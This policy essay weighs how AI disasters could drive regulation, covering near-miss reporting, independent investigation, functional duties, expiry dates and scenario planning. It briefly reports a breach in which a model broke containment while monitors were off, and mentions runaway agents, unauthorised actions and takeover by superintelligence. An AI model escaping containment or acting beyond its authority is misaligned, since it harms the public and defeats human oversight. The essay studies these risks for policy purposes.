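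Given these conditions, a blackout across several countries is the most likely of the four disasters to lead to a treaty, provided investigators could show that an agent caused it. A failing ambulance program in one country looks more like Three Mile Island, which led to no treaty. Even after the blackout, governments would have no AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency to draft a treaty.

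*Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for a halt to frontier AI, argues that a superintelligent AI bent on killing everyone would leave no survivors to learn from the disaster. Any disaster that people survived would therefore come from a weaker system, and they would draw lessons about weaker systems. After an AI-aided biological attack, companies might argue that they should hurry to build AI that defends against pandemics. If the attackers had tricked a model into helping, companies might say the model was too stupid to notice and should be made smarter.

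The argument depends on the claim that a superintelligent AI would leave no second chance, which many researchers dispute. A weaker version holds without that claim, because companies with something to sell will offer their own interpretation of any disaster. The website's historical example is less convincing. It says that Covid-19 should have led to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, since a laboratory leak might have caused the pandemic, but that most of this research continues. Scientists still disagree about whether there was a leak, so the example is at least as good evidence that an unclear cause prevents reform. The cause of an AI disaster could be just as unclear. If a faulty model killed patients in dozens of hospitals, some hospitals would probably blame a power cut or a bad software update at first, and the public might have lost interest by the time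 investigators found the common cause.

The website also points out that some American officials had wanted to remove Iraq's government before 9/11 and used the attacks to do it, although Iraq was largely unconnected with them. Similarly, a minor AI disaster could lead to a reform as broad as a ban on superintelligence, if enough officials already wanted one. But the Iraq example also shows that a prepared group can use a disaster to push through a bad policy as easily as a good one.

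Another view is that rules drawn from real events, however specific, are better than speculative ones. Before an event, a legislator has to guess both the danger and the remedy, and may burden useful products to prevent something that never happens. The July breach gives this view some support. Zvi says that a power to halt a company's internal use of a model was politically hopeless before the breach, despite good arguments for it, and that the breach made it a realistic demand. The breach also brought publicity to the kill switch bill and led to the clause about models that break containment. It was persuasive evidence that unreleased models can be dangerous, but not evidence about which other dangers the same law should cover.

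### Reporting near misses

A regulator that hears only about catastrophes will learn slowly, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose that AI incidents with more than 50 victims happen once in ten years on average, those with more than five victims happen five times, and near misses happen 25 times. If incidents are independent, the chance that a regulator receives at least one report in its first two years is:

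- more than 50 victims: 1 − exp(−0.2) = 18%
- more than five victims: 1 − exp(−1) = 63%
- near misses: 1 − exp(−5) = 99%

Aviation offers a well-known example of the value of sharing information about near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early towards Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. The American government created one in 1976. NASA runs it, and crews can report errors to it in confidence.

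There is some evidence that organisations learn from minor incidents, but in Madsen's coal mine study, minor accidents improved safety only slightly and briefly. Reporting also depends on staff recognising an incident, which OpenAI's staff failed to do in May. Confidentiality encourages reports but can keep the lessons from other companies and the public. Anthropic's framework would share reports with federal agencies and national laboratories and exempt them from public records laws. An AI version of the NASA system would also need to tell other developers what had gone wrong.

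### Independent investigation

If Anyone Builds It contrasts AI companies with American aviation, where exhaustive investigation of every crash has helped keep fatal accidents below one per 20 million flight hours. It credits the FAA, but the separate National Transportation Safety Board leads the investigations, so the FAA does not judge its own rules. Better engines, training and navigation also made flying safer, and nobody knows how much of the safety record is due to investigation.

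According to the website, the method probably wouldn't work for AI. After a fire killed the Apollo 1 crew during a launch rehearsal in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking cooling pipe. AI developers don't design the internal mechanisms of the models they train, so an investigator can't inspect a model and find the faulty part. Developers usually retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. But investigators don't always need to understand the mechanism. In the July breach, monitors had been switched off and warnings dismissed, which any accident investigator would recognise as faults.

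Unlike an inquiry into one disaster, a permanent investigation agency would see different kinds of incident. Haunschild and Sullivan's airline study suggests that such variety helps, at least in smaller organisations. An agency that examined both a failed ambulance program and a runaway AI agent might notice that in each case nobody had the job of acting on an alarm.

### Duties stated by function

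A law can require developers to monitor their models for attempts to break into other companies' computers, or it can require them to detect and stop any action a model has no authority to take. The second duty would also cover an agent that moves money or deletes records without authority. The reinforced cockpit door, the ship's radio watch and the nuclear warning treaty that followed Chernobyl are broad in the same way.

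Broad duties are harder to enforce, because a company and a regulator can honestly disagree about what they require. The principle of proportionality in Britain's influenza strategy was too vague to help planners much, and the FRONTIER Act has a similar problem. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard can apply to any danger, but two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. It would need worked examples, and officials would have to choose them from more than one kind of disaster, or in practice the standard would cover only the kind in the examples.

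### Review and expiry dates

The law professor Roberta Romano has argued that financial laws passed in a crisis should expire after a fixed period unless Congress renews them. She thinks legislators act before they understand what went wrong and adopt whatever proposals are at hand, and that the resulting laws are very hard to repeal. An expiry date forces Congress to review the law when it knows more.

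The main objection to expiry dates, made by John Coffee of Columbia Law School, is that ordinary investors have influence only in the short period after a crisis, while the industry can lobby for years. An expiry date would give the industry a second chance to defeat the reform when few people are watching. Reforms can be weakened even without an expiry date, as American bank rules were in 2018 and 2019. Expiry dates also don't guarantee a serious review, since lawmakers can easily renew everything. Congress set expiry dates for several surveillance powers it created after 9/11, and renewed the best known for almost two decades before they lapsed in 2020.

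For rules that protect people from large disasters, a compulsory review carries less risk than an expiry date, because the rule stays unless officials change it. Expiry suits rules that copy the details of one event, such as the ban on passengers carrying printer cartridges. The Montreal Protocol used a third approach, which The Option Space calls "start-and-strengthen". Governments agreed on modest limits first and tightened them later, and they have phased out 98% of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer compared with 1990 levels. Scientists could measure those chemicals, but nobody has an equally good measure of how dangerous an AI model is. Officials would therefore find it harder to agree on when to tighten an AI rule, or by how much.

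### Planning for several disasters

Heather Hallett's Recommendation 3, that governments should plan with several scenarios, applies to AI with little change. The leading AI companies may not be following it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* mentions reports that they are preparing for a catastrophe by running scenarios in which a runaway AI causes havoc. Such a scenario would test a company's shutdown procedures, but not its response if a customer had used its model to make a virus.

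Legislative staff could test a draft law against the four invented disasters in an afternoon, asking which ones it would cover and who would have the power to act. They would notice that Anthropic's draft omits chemical weapons and public services. They might leave public services to the states or to a different law, which would be reasonable as long as the federal law did not also stop the states from acting.

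The best evidence for using several scenarios comes from cases where relying on one failed, such as the British SARS figures and the Federal Reserve's scenario of falling interest rates. It is harder to find an organisation that planned for several and did better in a disaster as a result. The four scenarios described here can also become a fixed list. They all involve dangers that people were already discussing in 2026, so a drafter who tested a law only against them could miss another, such as many companies' AI agents making the same mistake on the same day.
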